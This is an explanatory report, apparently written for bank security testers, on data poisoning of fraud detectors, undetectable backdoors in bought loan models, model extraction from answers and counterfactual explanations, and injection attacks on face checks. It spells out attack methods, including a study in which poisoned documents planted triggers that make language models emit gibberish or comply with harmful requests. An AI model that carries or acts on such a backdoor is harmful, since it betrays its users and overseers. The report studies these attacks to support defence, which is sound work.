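The defence nearly stopped the less-informed attackers when the detector used XGBoost. Most of the reductions in stolen money were far larger than the random variation in the results. The defence helped the active-learning detector least, and under one black-box plan the attacker stole 31.89% more from it with the defence than without. (The paper's introduction mistakenly presents this figure as the smallest reduction.) That increase may be chance, since the outlier filters, which didn't help, produced swings of the same size. But the defence's average results on this detector were weak, so a bank that uses active learning has little reason to rely on it.

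The defence works mainly by blocking the first theft. If one gets through, the amounts stolen can still grow quickly in later rounds, and a white-box attacker still goes undetected, although he steals less. The bank also needs clean data to start with. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate transfers would then wrongly flag about 5,700 to 9,100. Even before the defence was added, the detectors raised roughly four to eight false alarms for each fraud they caught. A bank whose staff can inspect only 1% of transfers could not run them at these settings, and the study does not show how much the defence would help at a stricter limit on alerts.

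### Other evidence of poisoning

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that a model caught 88% of insurance frauds before poisoning and 47% after. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, attributes the drop to flipping 5% of the labels. The Milan attacker cannot change labels, and the share of the data he corrupts is at least 200 times smaller. The poisoning also cut the model's overall accuracy from 97% to 75%, which any routine performance check should reveal. The study gives banks good reason to protect their labels from insiders, but it has little bearing on a thief who slips in a hundred transfers.

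*CatBack* (2025) shows that poisoned tabular data can also plant backdoors, including in XGBoost models. All of these results come from simulations or experiments, so they are evidence that poisoning can work, but not that criminals use it. The attempt to retrain Google's spam filter was a real attack, but its target was not a bank.

Criminals may poison detectors without meaning to. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), fraudsters tend to repeat attacks that succeed undetected and give up those that fail. If victims do not complain and the bank retrains on those payments, its next model learns to treat such fraud as normal. This would look the same in the bank's records as deliberate poisoning and require the same repairs.

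### Testing the retraining pipeline

Testing the finished model can find frauds that pass today, but it doesn't cover how the bank labels them and trains the next version. To test for poisoning, the tester needs a copy of the whole pipeline, including the feature code, labelling rules, training code and several months of old records.

The tester can then replay an attack through several retrainings. In *AdvBench*, a Milan master's thesis, Biarese built a framework for this and ran different attacks against detectors that retrained every two weeks. Gradient-based attacks generally stole far less than those that relied only on a surrogate's decisions, so a tester who used only gradient-based attacks could badly underestimate the losses. Outside finance, *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) similarly simulates poisoning of a malware detector that retrains automatically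 on new samples.

A bank's replay should include the control that the Milan study lacks. The tester runs the attack twice with the same victims, once normally and once with the attacker's transfers left out of the training data but kept in the customers' histories. If the attacker steals 300,000 euros in the first run and 280,000 in the second, poisoning adds little and the bank should concentrate on evasion. If the attacker steals only 100,000 in the second, a longer wait before labelling could be worthwhile. The tester should also simulate customers' complaints, using delays from the bank's own records.

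The tester should also trace who can write to each source of training data. Customers and shops add records whenever they make or receive a payment. A call-centre employee who can close a complaint as "customer error" may be able to get a fraud labelled as legitimate, and an engineer with database access could change thousands of labels at once. The tester can check each route by inserting a harmless marked record and seeing whether it reaches the training data. For banks that start from a model made elsewhere, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) suggests signed and authenticated models. These stop someone from swapping in a poisoned copy but don't help if the original was poisoned.

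The tester can also train one model with a group of suspect records and one without. The group might be all undisputed payments to recipients that first appeared in the past two months. If payments to one shop get a fraud score of 0.10 with those records and 0.75 without them, investigators should look at the shop. In a separate run, the tester should remove the same number of random records to see how much the scores change by chance. This method depends on suspecting the right records. If it finds poison, the bank must correct the stored data as well as the model, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes the same danger in network security, where a detector replays a corrupted record at every later update.

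Random audits can find poison that nobody suspects, but they take a lot of staff time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that a bank automate decisions only where recent random audits support doing so. In a simulation on IEEE-CIS data, this approach automated 84.4% of decisions, but staff still reviewed 24.1% of payments, which implies they audited about one in ten of the automated decisions. If 100 poisoned transfers are among a bank's approved payments, auditing a random 10% of those payments would find about ten of them. Auditing 1% would find one on average, and would miss all 100 more than a third of the time.

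## A bought-in loan model with a backdoor no test can find

A bank that buys a finished loan model may be unable to audit the training records and code, as it could if it retrained the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in any model so that no practical test of the model's answers will find it. For some simple neural networks, even a tester who reads every weight cannot tell that the backdoor is there.

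"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model uses the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It does well when the bank checks its accuracy on applications withheld from Snoogle. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them. The accuracy check misses the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger.

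### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature is a string of bits that proves who approved a message. The signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Software companies use signatures to prove that an update is genuine.

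Snoogle could combine an honestly trained model with a signature checker, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model gives the decision Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it gives the honest model's answer. The two models therefore differ only on applications with a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that much of modern cryptography also needs.

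CoEvA2, the search that found weaknesses in the Luxembourg overdraft model, would not help find this backdoor. An almost valid signature has no effect on the model's score, so the scores can't guide the search towards a valid one.

A tester who can open the model may notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this construction. The tester would then know that a backdoor exists but could not use it, since the model contains only the public key. Likewise, a Snoogle customer who has bought ten doctored applications cannot work out how to make an eleventh.

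### Fitting a signature into a loan application

The theorem requires an input with enough room for a signature, and a short loan form may not have it. One widely used type of signature is 512 bits long. A loan amount of up to 10,000 euros, stated to the cent, has about a million possible values, or just under 20 bits. Snoogle would therefore need to overwrite about 26 such fields, rather than just the last digits of one amount.

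A shorter secret code would fit, but a tester with a copy of the model could find it by chance, since a 20-bit code would match about one random application in a million. Free-text fields and scanned payslips have much more room for a code. The bank's software may also turn the raw application into features before it reaches the model, and the signature would have to survive that step. The signature backdoor is therefore a more realistic threat to models that read documents or photographs than to one that reads a dozen numbers.

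### When reading the weights does not help

The stronger theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a neural network with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws many random waves over the inputs, keeps them fixed and learns only how much each wave should count towards the decision. A dishonest trainer can follow this method exactly on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random numbers, drawing the waves from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret key to an application then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses each wave's contribution and therefore the decision.

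The bank may inspect all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, but it would have to detect the regularity to distinguish this model from a clean one. That is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports an implementation of the first construction.

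This backdoor is harder to detect than the signature-based one, but its key is easier to steal. The key is the same for every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, then use it on any application. A single informant among Snoogle's customers could therefore give the bank proof of the backdoor.

### Why inspection cannot certify such a model

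If an honest supplier can train models whose decisions no small change to any application can reverse, a bank cannot have an efficient program that reliably certifies this property by reading a model's weights. Such a program would certify the honest model and reject the backdoored one, in which every application has a nearby version that reverses the decision. It would therefore distinguish the two models, which the theorem rules out.

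An efficient inspection program must therefore either certify some backdoored models or fail to certify nearly all honest ones. A program that issues only correct certificates would have to do the latter, so it would be useless for models of this kind.

Even if the argument holds, a certificate could still be valid for changes smaller than the ones the backdoor needs. The argument applies only to types of model in which someone can plant a backdoor that inspecting the weights does not reveal, so it does not rule out robustness certificates for tree ensembles, whose rules a program can analyse directly.

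### How far the theorems reach

A tester who can read the model can find some backdoors, so Goldwasser and colleagues go too far in concluding that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that their white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The large euro-area banks in the ECB workshops mainly used decision trees for credit. If a bank ordered a forest of 500 shallow trees and received one with a signature checker attached, it could find the checker by opening the file.

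Later researchers have tried to extend the white-box result. One approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two that compute the same thing. It works for arbitrary neural networks and language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes it as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits. A bank that expected an ordinary network would have reason to question a model containing such circuits.

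Two 2026 preprints make stronger claims. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* claims that backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers can be provably undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* claims that such networks can contain backdoors no algorithm could detect, even with unlimited computing power. If these results hold up, they matter more for a bank's face checks than for a tree-based credit model.

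The theorems also apply only if whoever trains the model is dishonest. That could be the supplier or an engineer who controls its random number generator. A customer who slips bad records into the training data has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical defences can find traces of them. A bank that trains its own model, with its own code and random numbers, avoids the risk of a dishonest supplier.

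### Remedies from the original paper

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to make a bought model safer without detecting the backdoor. One is verified training, in which the supplier proves that it ran an agreed training method correctly. The bank must also supply the random numbers used in training or make sure they are genuinely random, because a supplier can plant the white-box backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than honest training. Verified training suits a bank that rents computing power, but it is hard to apply when the bank is paying for the supplier's expertise and has no agreed method to verify.

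The bank could instead train the delivered network a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any neural network, with only a modest increase in size, so that the standard training procedure leaves it unchanged. This might protect the backdoor but expose the supplier, because weights that do not change at all under further training would be suspicious. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training is an open question.

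The third remedy is to average the model's scores over several randomly altered copies of each application. If the trigger changes the loan amount by a few cents and the bank adds random amounts of up to 100 euros, the trigger should have little effect on the average. But a supplier who knows how large the random amounts are can design a larger trigger, and increasing the amounts makes the model less accurate.

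Rounding is a cruder version of the same idea. If the bank rounds loan amounts of up to 10,000 euros to the nearest hundred, only about 100 values remain, which can carry fewer than seven bits of information. Rounding has almost no downside for the bank, but the supplier could move the trigger to another field.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging also fails if a dishonest supplier makes the model wrong for a chosen person and for every application close to that person's. The altered copies then get the same wrong answer, so averaging doesn't correct the error, which affects too few applications to show up in an accuracy test. This attack suits a secret list of favoured applicants better than a profile-cleaning service, but a bank would want protection against both.

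Their own defence runs the model on applications far from the suspicious one. In an invented example, the true risk of default follows a straight-line formula, and the backdoored model gives a fraudster a risk of 0.05 when the correct figure is 0.40. The bank makes up two applications on a random line through the fraudster's, one and two steps away, and the model scores them 0.37 and 0.34. Extending the line back to the fraudster gives 0.40. The bank repeats this with many random lines and takes the median of the results, so a few wrong scores do no harm.

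This works because each made-up application, taken alone, looks like a random draw from the whole population. To corrupt most of the answers, the supplier would have to make the model inaccurate on ordinary applications, which the bank can measure. The bank gets essentially the same clean answer whether or not the model had a backdoor, so it doesn't need to know whether there was one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this with washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

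The straight-line method requires the true outcomes to lie very close to a straight-line formula and every possible application to be equally likely. Real loan data break the second condition, because people with high incomes tend to ask for larger loans. The method also magnifies errors. With 46 features, the number in the Luxembourg model, guaranteeing a cleaned score accurate to within 0.05 requires original scores within about 0.00005 of the true outcomes on most applications. A borrower either repays or defaults, so the outcomes are 0 or 1, and no useful score could be that close to them. An improved version allows for random noise in the outcomes, but only if the noise does not depend on the application, and with yes-or-no outcomes it does.

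Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for more complicated formulas and for some rules with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For a rule that checks at most three inputs per case, their theorem requires the bought model to make at most one error in about 2,300 cases, while the Luxembourg forest made about one in five.

Removal is also worthwhile only if it is cheaper than training a new model, and the researchers prove that no removal method is cheaper for every kind of data. A bank with hundreds of thousands of past loans could train its own tree ensemble at modest cost. Removal would be more valuable for large image or language models, but the theorems do not cover the data those models use. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models in future.

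### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

Large language models present a different danger. Their developers train them on text that strangers publish on the web, so someone outside the supplier can plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The AI company Anthropic collaborated on the study with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

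The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Publishing 250 is far easier, so the assumption made large models look much safer than they are.

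A bank would fear other backdoors more than one that produces gibberish, although gibberish is easy to measure. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. In separate experiments, they poisoned the fine-tuning of two existing models so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

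The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies of this question were inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. A backdoor that made a bank's assistant reveal customer data only in certain circumstances might need more documents. The researchers did not test fraud or credit models, and their results give no reason to think that these backdoors are undetectable.

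### What a buyer can check

In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley responds to the 250-document result by arguing that organisations have examined what models produce and largely ignored the data that go into them. A useful provenance record for a loan model would list the sources of the training data, the code versions, any components from other companies and the people who ran the training. The record is most useful if the bank, or a laboratory that both sides trust, can use it to train the model again.

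For this rebuild, the bank should choose the seed, a starting number from which a standard generator produces all the random numbers. If the rebuilt model matches the delivered file exactly, the supplier cannot have tampered with the random numbers. A list of random numbers from the supplier would be much weaker evidence, because the white-box theorem holds even when the tester can see the random numbers. A rebuild repeats any poisoning in the data and any dishonest step in the code, so someone still has to examine both. Rebuilding is practical for a tree ensemble but far too expensive for a large language model.

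Digital signatures, the technique behind Snoogle's trigger, can also protect model files. The supplier signs the file, and the bank checks the signature each time it loads the model. This guards against a swapped copy but not against a dishonest supplier. The bank should also confirm that the file in use is the one its testers examined.

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software. Opening a file in Python's pickle format, a common way to store models, can run code hidden in it, and that code could steal customer records before the bank scores any loans with the model. The bank should scan such files and first open them on an isolated machine. A safer option is to require a format that stores only data, such as safetensors for neural networks or XGBoost's JSON format for trees. Scanning will not find a backdoor in the weights, but a data-only format gives a supplier fewer places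 to hide a signature checker.

Before the bank buys the model, it needs a contract that lets it or an independent laboratory see the data and code, choose the seed, rebuild the model and alter its inputs. The contract should also require the supplier to announce every change and deliver a newly signed file. EU rules on technology suppliers already require some of these terms. A clause that makes the supplier pay for losses from a backdoor may be hard to enforce, because a bank that cannot detect the backdoor will struggle to prove it in court. The bank would get better protection from a clause that lets it reject the model and recover its money if a rebuild does not match the delivered version.

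## Copying a lending model from its answers and explanations

Model extraction lets an attacker copy a lender's model from its answers, without access to the model file. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) names two motives, stealing intellectual property and preparing another attack.

A rival lender might copy a lending model to avoid the cost of developing one, which includes losses from years of bad loans. A fraudster might want a copy to practise on, since a search like CoEvA2 needs thousands of queries. Someone else might use a copy to learn about the people whose records trained the original.

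### Solving for the weights

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known early attack, which treats each answer as an equation and solves for the model's unknown weights. A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 exact probabilities are enough to recover them, provided each query adds information the others don't.

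Suppose an online lender's model uses monthly income in thousands of euros and the number of missed payments in the past year. It returns the probability *p* that the applicant will repay. The attacker converts each probability back into the model's total, *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Income | Missed payments | Probability returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
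| 2 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 |

An extra thousand euros of income adds 1 to the total, and a missed payment subtracts 1.5. The constant must then be −2, because an income of 2 with no missed payments gives a total of 0. The attacker now has the whole model:

*s* = −2 + 1 × income − 1.5 × missed payments

The attacker can use the copied model to score anyone. An applicant with 4,000 euros a month and one missed payment has a total of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. For a model with 46 inputs, the attack would take 47 queries.

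Simple models that return precise scores can be copied exactly, although NIST's guidance calls exact extraction impossible. An equation-solving attack takes one to four queries per parameter, according to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022). The attacker must know the type of model, but the queries don't have to resemble real people's data. More complex models take far more queries. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives an average of 54,100 queries for a perfect copy of a neural network with only 20 hidden units.

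Hiding the probabilities makes the attack slower but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.50 and reveals only the decision. The attacker can search a 10,000-euro range of incomes by trying 5,000 euros, then 2,500 if approved, and continuing to halve the range. Ten queries locate the lowest acceptable income to within 10 euros. He does this once for applicants with no missed payments and once for those with one, and finds limits of about 2,000 and 3,500 euros. These twenty queries give him the lender's rule, but not its probabilities. The same method would take about 460 queries for 46 inputs.

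### What one explanation adds

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Suppose a model has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and a straight line separates rejections from approvals. The lender rejects an applicant at (0, 0) and tells him that the nearest approved point is (3, 4).

The boundary must be perpendicular to the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), because otherwise some other point on it would be closer to (0, 0). Every such perpendicular has the form 3*x* + 4*y* = *c*, and this one passes through (3, 4), so *c* = 9 + 16 = 25. The attacker can now tell that the lender would approve (5, 3), where 3*x* + 4*y* is 27, and refuse (5, 2), where it is 23.

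*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single exact counterfactual reveals the boundary of any linear model, however many inputs it has, if the lender measures closeness by straight-line distance or another smooth measure.

It fails if the lender adds up the changes to each input instead. The nearest approved point to (0, 0) is then (0, 6.25), because *y* has the larger weight and changing it alone gives the smallest total. This gives the attacker one point on the boundary but not the boundary's slope. Otto and colleagues show that *p* + 1 counterfactuals are enough in such cases, where *p* is the number of inputs, so a model with 46 inputs would take 47. A lender is more likely to give this kind of explanation, since "raise your income by 300 euros" is easier to follow than small changes to 46 fields.

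Some lenders might prefer a counterfactual with a safety margin, so that an applicant who slightly misses the target still gets the loan. An attacker who knows the size of the margin can still copy the model and only has to send an ordinary query along with each counterfactual one.

Otto and colleagues assume that every input is a continuous number that the attacker can set freely, and that the lender computes the true nearest counterfactual. Real applications contain yes-or-no fields and credit-bureau records, and explanation software often returns a counterfactual that is close but not the nearest. The proofs are therefore best read as a warning only about automated services that return exact counterfactuals from a linear model.

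### Exact copies of tree ensembles

Tree ensembles matter more for the large euro-area banks, which mainly use them for credit. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack that copies every decision of a tree or forest.

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income is above 3 and whose requested loan is at most 6, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The attack proceeds as follows:

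1. The attacker asks about the centre of the whole range, (5, 5). The lender approves it, and the nearest refusal lies where the loan passes 6. The attacker splits the range there.
2. He asks about the centre of the part with loans above 6. The lender refuses it and finds no approval anywhere in that part, so the attacker marks all of it as refused.
3. He asks about the centre of the part with loans up to 6. The lender approves it, and the nearest refusal lies at an income of 3, so he splits again.
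4. He asks about the two remaining parts. Neither contains a change of decision, and the copy is complete after five queries.

Khouna and colleagues tested this on random forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States. The query counts are averages over five runs. A node is a question or a final answer in a tree.

| Trees | Nodes | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
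| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Bigger forests gave little protection. Doubling the number of nodes raised the number of queries needed by only about 30%, because many trees make the same distinctions.

These counts probably make the attack look like a bigger threat to lenders than it is. The COMPAS data have only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each input. Ten thresholds on each of five inputs could require on the order of 100,000 queries, and ten on each of 14 inputs on the order of 100 trillion. Khouna and colleagues used two credit datasets, one with 14 inputs, but only to attack single trees.

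The attack also requires the lender to find the nearest point where the decision changes within any region the attacker names, and to report truthfully when there is none. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies offering explanations rarely provide this service.

Less exact explanations would not make a lender safe, though. Khouna and colleagues also ran two older attacks that train a surrogate on the model's answers and counterfactuals. With 3,000 queries and approximate counterfactuals, the surrogates agreed with the COMPAS forests on 98% to 100% of test cases. These attacks don't prove that the surrogate is equivalent to the original model, but a fraudster would hardly need that proof.

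### Which parts of an explanation help a thief

Many explanation tools do not give counterfactuals. SHAP, a widely used method, assigns each input a number for how much it pushed the score up or down. LIME divides each numerical input into ranges before fitting a simple model around one case, so its explanations also include the edges of those ranges.

An earlier attack, Autolycus, used both kinds of explanation to choose its next queries. Magara and colleagues studied which parts of the attack made it effective. They attacked five types of model on six public datasets, none about credit, with at most 1,000 queries each (100 for the smallest dataset). The attacker received probabilities and knew the type of model.

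| What the attacker uses | Average agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 68.8% |
| LIME's ranking of inputs | 69.6% |
| LIME's ranking and range edges | 76.3% |
| Range edges from the attacker's own data | 76.8% |
| The same, with better-placed queries (CUTPURSE) | 80.1% |

Knowing which inputs mattered most gave no consistent advantage. In a direct comparison, choosing inputs by their SHAP ranking was 0.16 percentage points worse than choosing them at random, well within the margin of error. The edges of the ranges helped much more, by up to 41 percentage points on one dataset.

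But by default, LIME's edges are the quartiles of a set of background records, the values that divide the records into four equal groups. A rival lender could compute similar quartiles from its own customers' incomes. On one dataset, a single example from each class was enough to match the benefit of the service's own edges. The service's edges were clearly better, by about five points, only when the attacker had no examples from most classes.

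CUTPURSE, the attack that Magara and colleagues built from these findings, does not request explanations. It sends more varied queries and searches between pairs of cases with different decisions to find the decision boundary. A lender that disables LIME's range edges would stop Autolycus from using them but would gain little against CUTPURSE. With only 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than Autolycus because it used about half of them on these searches.

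A refusal letter that lists the main reasons resembles a ranking without the numbers, so the result about rankings matters for lending. Magara and colleagues tested rankings only as a guide to the next query, so they have not shown that disclosing reasons is harmless. Still, their result is some evidence that an ordinary refusal letter helps a thief much less than a counterfactual does.

### What lenders must tell applicants

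A lender in the United States cannot stop explaining its refusals, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require it to give a refused consumer the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can therefore comply by giving a reason such as "length of residence", without revealing any threshold.

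The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors behind it. A three-digit score gives much more detail than a refusal, but it usually comes from a credit bureau's model, not the lender's.

EU law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a significant, fully automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving the person a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to the information against the company's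 interest in secrecy.

From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive also entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. Khouna and colleagues cite a different article, Article 13, as a source of pressure to provide explanations. That article covers what a system's supplier must tell the business that uses it, so it doesn't directly entitle rejected applicants to anything.

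None of these rules requires a lender to give the nearest approved point. A European lender could round its counterfactuals further into the approved region and still tell the truth. In the earlier example, it could round each value up to the next even number and answer (4, 4) instead of (3, 4). An attacker who took this for the nearest point would infer the boundary *x* + *y* = 8 and wrongly expect a refusal at (0, 7). The applicant would still have a target that leads to approval, though a slightly harder one than necessary.

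### What a query costs in real lending

A query to a lender may require a full credit application, with a name, a bureau check and perhaps a payslip, but researchers usually count queries without considering the effort each one takes. Someone who applied 47 times with a different income each time would soon prompt an investigation. The attacker also cannot set the inputs that come from the bureau.

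An applicant who controls only some of a model's inputs can't copy all of it, but may still learn enough to exploit it. Suppose a logistic model has 46 inputs, of which an applicant controls 16. For any one person, the other 30 contribute a fixed amount to the total. If the lender returns probabilities, 17 queries reveal the 16 weights and that fixed amount. This partial copy is useless to a rival lender because it doesn't show the effect of the bureau record, but it is enough for a fraudster to find the easiest lie that would work for that applicant.

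Online eligibility checks are easier to query than full applications, since many of them leave no record that other lenders can see. They can also reveal more if the lender sets its interest rate by risk, because the quoted rate is then a coarse version of the model's score.

Partners are the most plausible thieves, because brokers, comparison sites and shops that offer instalment plans send applications automatically and in volume. A partner with 2,000 genuine applications a day could add 20 invented ones, increasing its traffic by 1%, and reach 1,000 queries in 50 days. It may not need to invent any, since in the same 50 days it would see the lender's decisions on 100,000 real applications, which is a good training set for a surrogate. No query monitor would detect this, because the applications are genuine. The lender has to rely on a contract that forbids the partner from training models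 on the decisions, and on returning no more detail than the partner needs.

An attacker may also obtain explanations made for other people, for instance through a leak. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found several in which the attacker does this. A lender should therefore protect its stored refusal letters as well as the service that produces them.

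### Facts about the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a lending model, a correct inference could reveal that the person once borrowed from that lender. Models often behave differently on records they were trained on. According to Oksuz and colleagues, explanations can also expose this difference, for instance through the distance from a record to its counterfactual.

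False alarms limit the value of such an attack. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the data, and the attack flags half of them but also 5% of everyone else. It flags 50 people correctly and 495 wrongly. A tester should therefore report how many people in the data the attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate, rather than its average accuracy.

An attacker who has the model file may also be able to recover training data. Vidal and Ferry describe work that rebuilt a random forest's training records exactly, or nearly so, from the trained forest. The method uses the number of training records stored in the file for each branch. A copy made from counterfactuals reproduces the model's decisions but not these counts, so the method can't be used on it.

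### Measuring the risk

A tester can copy the model on a test machine and measure how often the copy and the original agree on applications that played no part in the attack. The number of queries should come from the threat model, perhaps 20 for an individual and 1,000 for a partner. To find out what explanations add, the tester should run the attack twice with the same budget and the same background knowledge, as Oksuz and colleagues recommend:

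added risk = agreement with explanations − agreement without them

Overall agreement can mislead, because if a lender refuses 80% of applicants, a worthless copy that refuses everyone agrees with it 80% of the time. CUTPURSE's results on census data have this weakness. Its copies agreed with four of the five models on 86% to 90% of people, but about three-quarters of the people in that dataset belong to one class. The tester should report agreement separately for approvals and refusals, and for applications near the threshold, where a fraudster would focus.

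The result also depends on which copy is reported. The original Autolycus evaluation trained several copies and reported the one that best matched the target on the test data. A real attacker could not choose a copy this way, because they would not have that data. Magara and colleagues instead reported the average across copies, and repeated each main comparison on ten separately trained targets.

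The tester next tests evasion on the copy. They take, say, 1,000 refused applications, use the copy to find valid changes that lead to approval, and send each changed application to the original model once. Suppose the original approves 350. This result needs a comparison, because a surrogate trained on leaked data, like the one in the Milan study, requires no queries. If such a surrogate gets 300 approvals here, the lender's answers have added only 50, and hiding them would do little good.

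### What the defences achieve

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. An attacker limited to 20 queries a day would take 150 days to make the 3,000 queries needed for one surrogate, and the lender may have replaced its model by then. At the same rate, a logistic model with 46 inputs that returns probabilities could be copied in less than three days. A limit per account also fails if the attacker controls many accounts, so the lender needs to set limits per partner and per device as well.

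Rounding probabilities does little to prevent copying. If the lender in the first example rounds to whole percentages, the attacker calculates weights of 0.99 and −1.52 instead of 1 and −1.5. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent gives 0.85 and −1.39. This copy still puts the lowest acceptable income for an applicant with one missed payment at about 3,640 euros, close to the true 3,500. Returning only a decision is a stronger measure, because the attacker in that example then needed 20 queries instead of three. Small random changes to explanations may achieve even less than rounding. In one study of image models that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, such changes altered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

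Query monitoring should catch a careless equation-solving attack, whose queries may describe applicants who could not exist. An attacker who spreads realistic applications over many identities is much harder to spot. Testers should therefore try adaptive attacks on the monitor. They should also count how often it flags honest applicants who try several loan amounts.

A watermark helps only after a theft. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same ones. This could support a lawsuit against a rival lender, but it would not stop a fraudster, who never shows his copy to anyone. Watermarks also suit lending poorly, because a logistic model has too few weights to hide many unusual answers, and a lender that plants wrong decisions in a credit model would have to explain them to its validators and perhaps to an applicant.

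## Laboratory tests of face checks for opening accounts

Face checks have a published standard and accredited laboratories, whereas a bank that pays for a test of its fraud or credit model has to rely on the tester's own attacks and pass marks. When someone opens an account online, the bank typically asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software then decides whether the face matches the document and whether a live person is in front of the camera. The laboratories mainly test the second decision, known as liveness detection.

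### Masks at the camera and video behind it

Presentation attacks and injection attacks are both evasion attacks. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo of the victim, a video on a screen or a silicone mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's images with his own before the software analyses them.

*Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft from the International Organization for Standardization, describes two main ways to inject video. The fraudster can install a virtual camera, a program that the bank's website detects as a real webcam, and play a deepfake through it. He can also tamper with the bank's app on his own phone so that it receives his video instead of the camera's.

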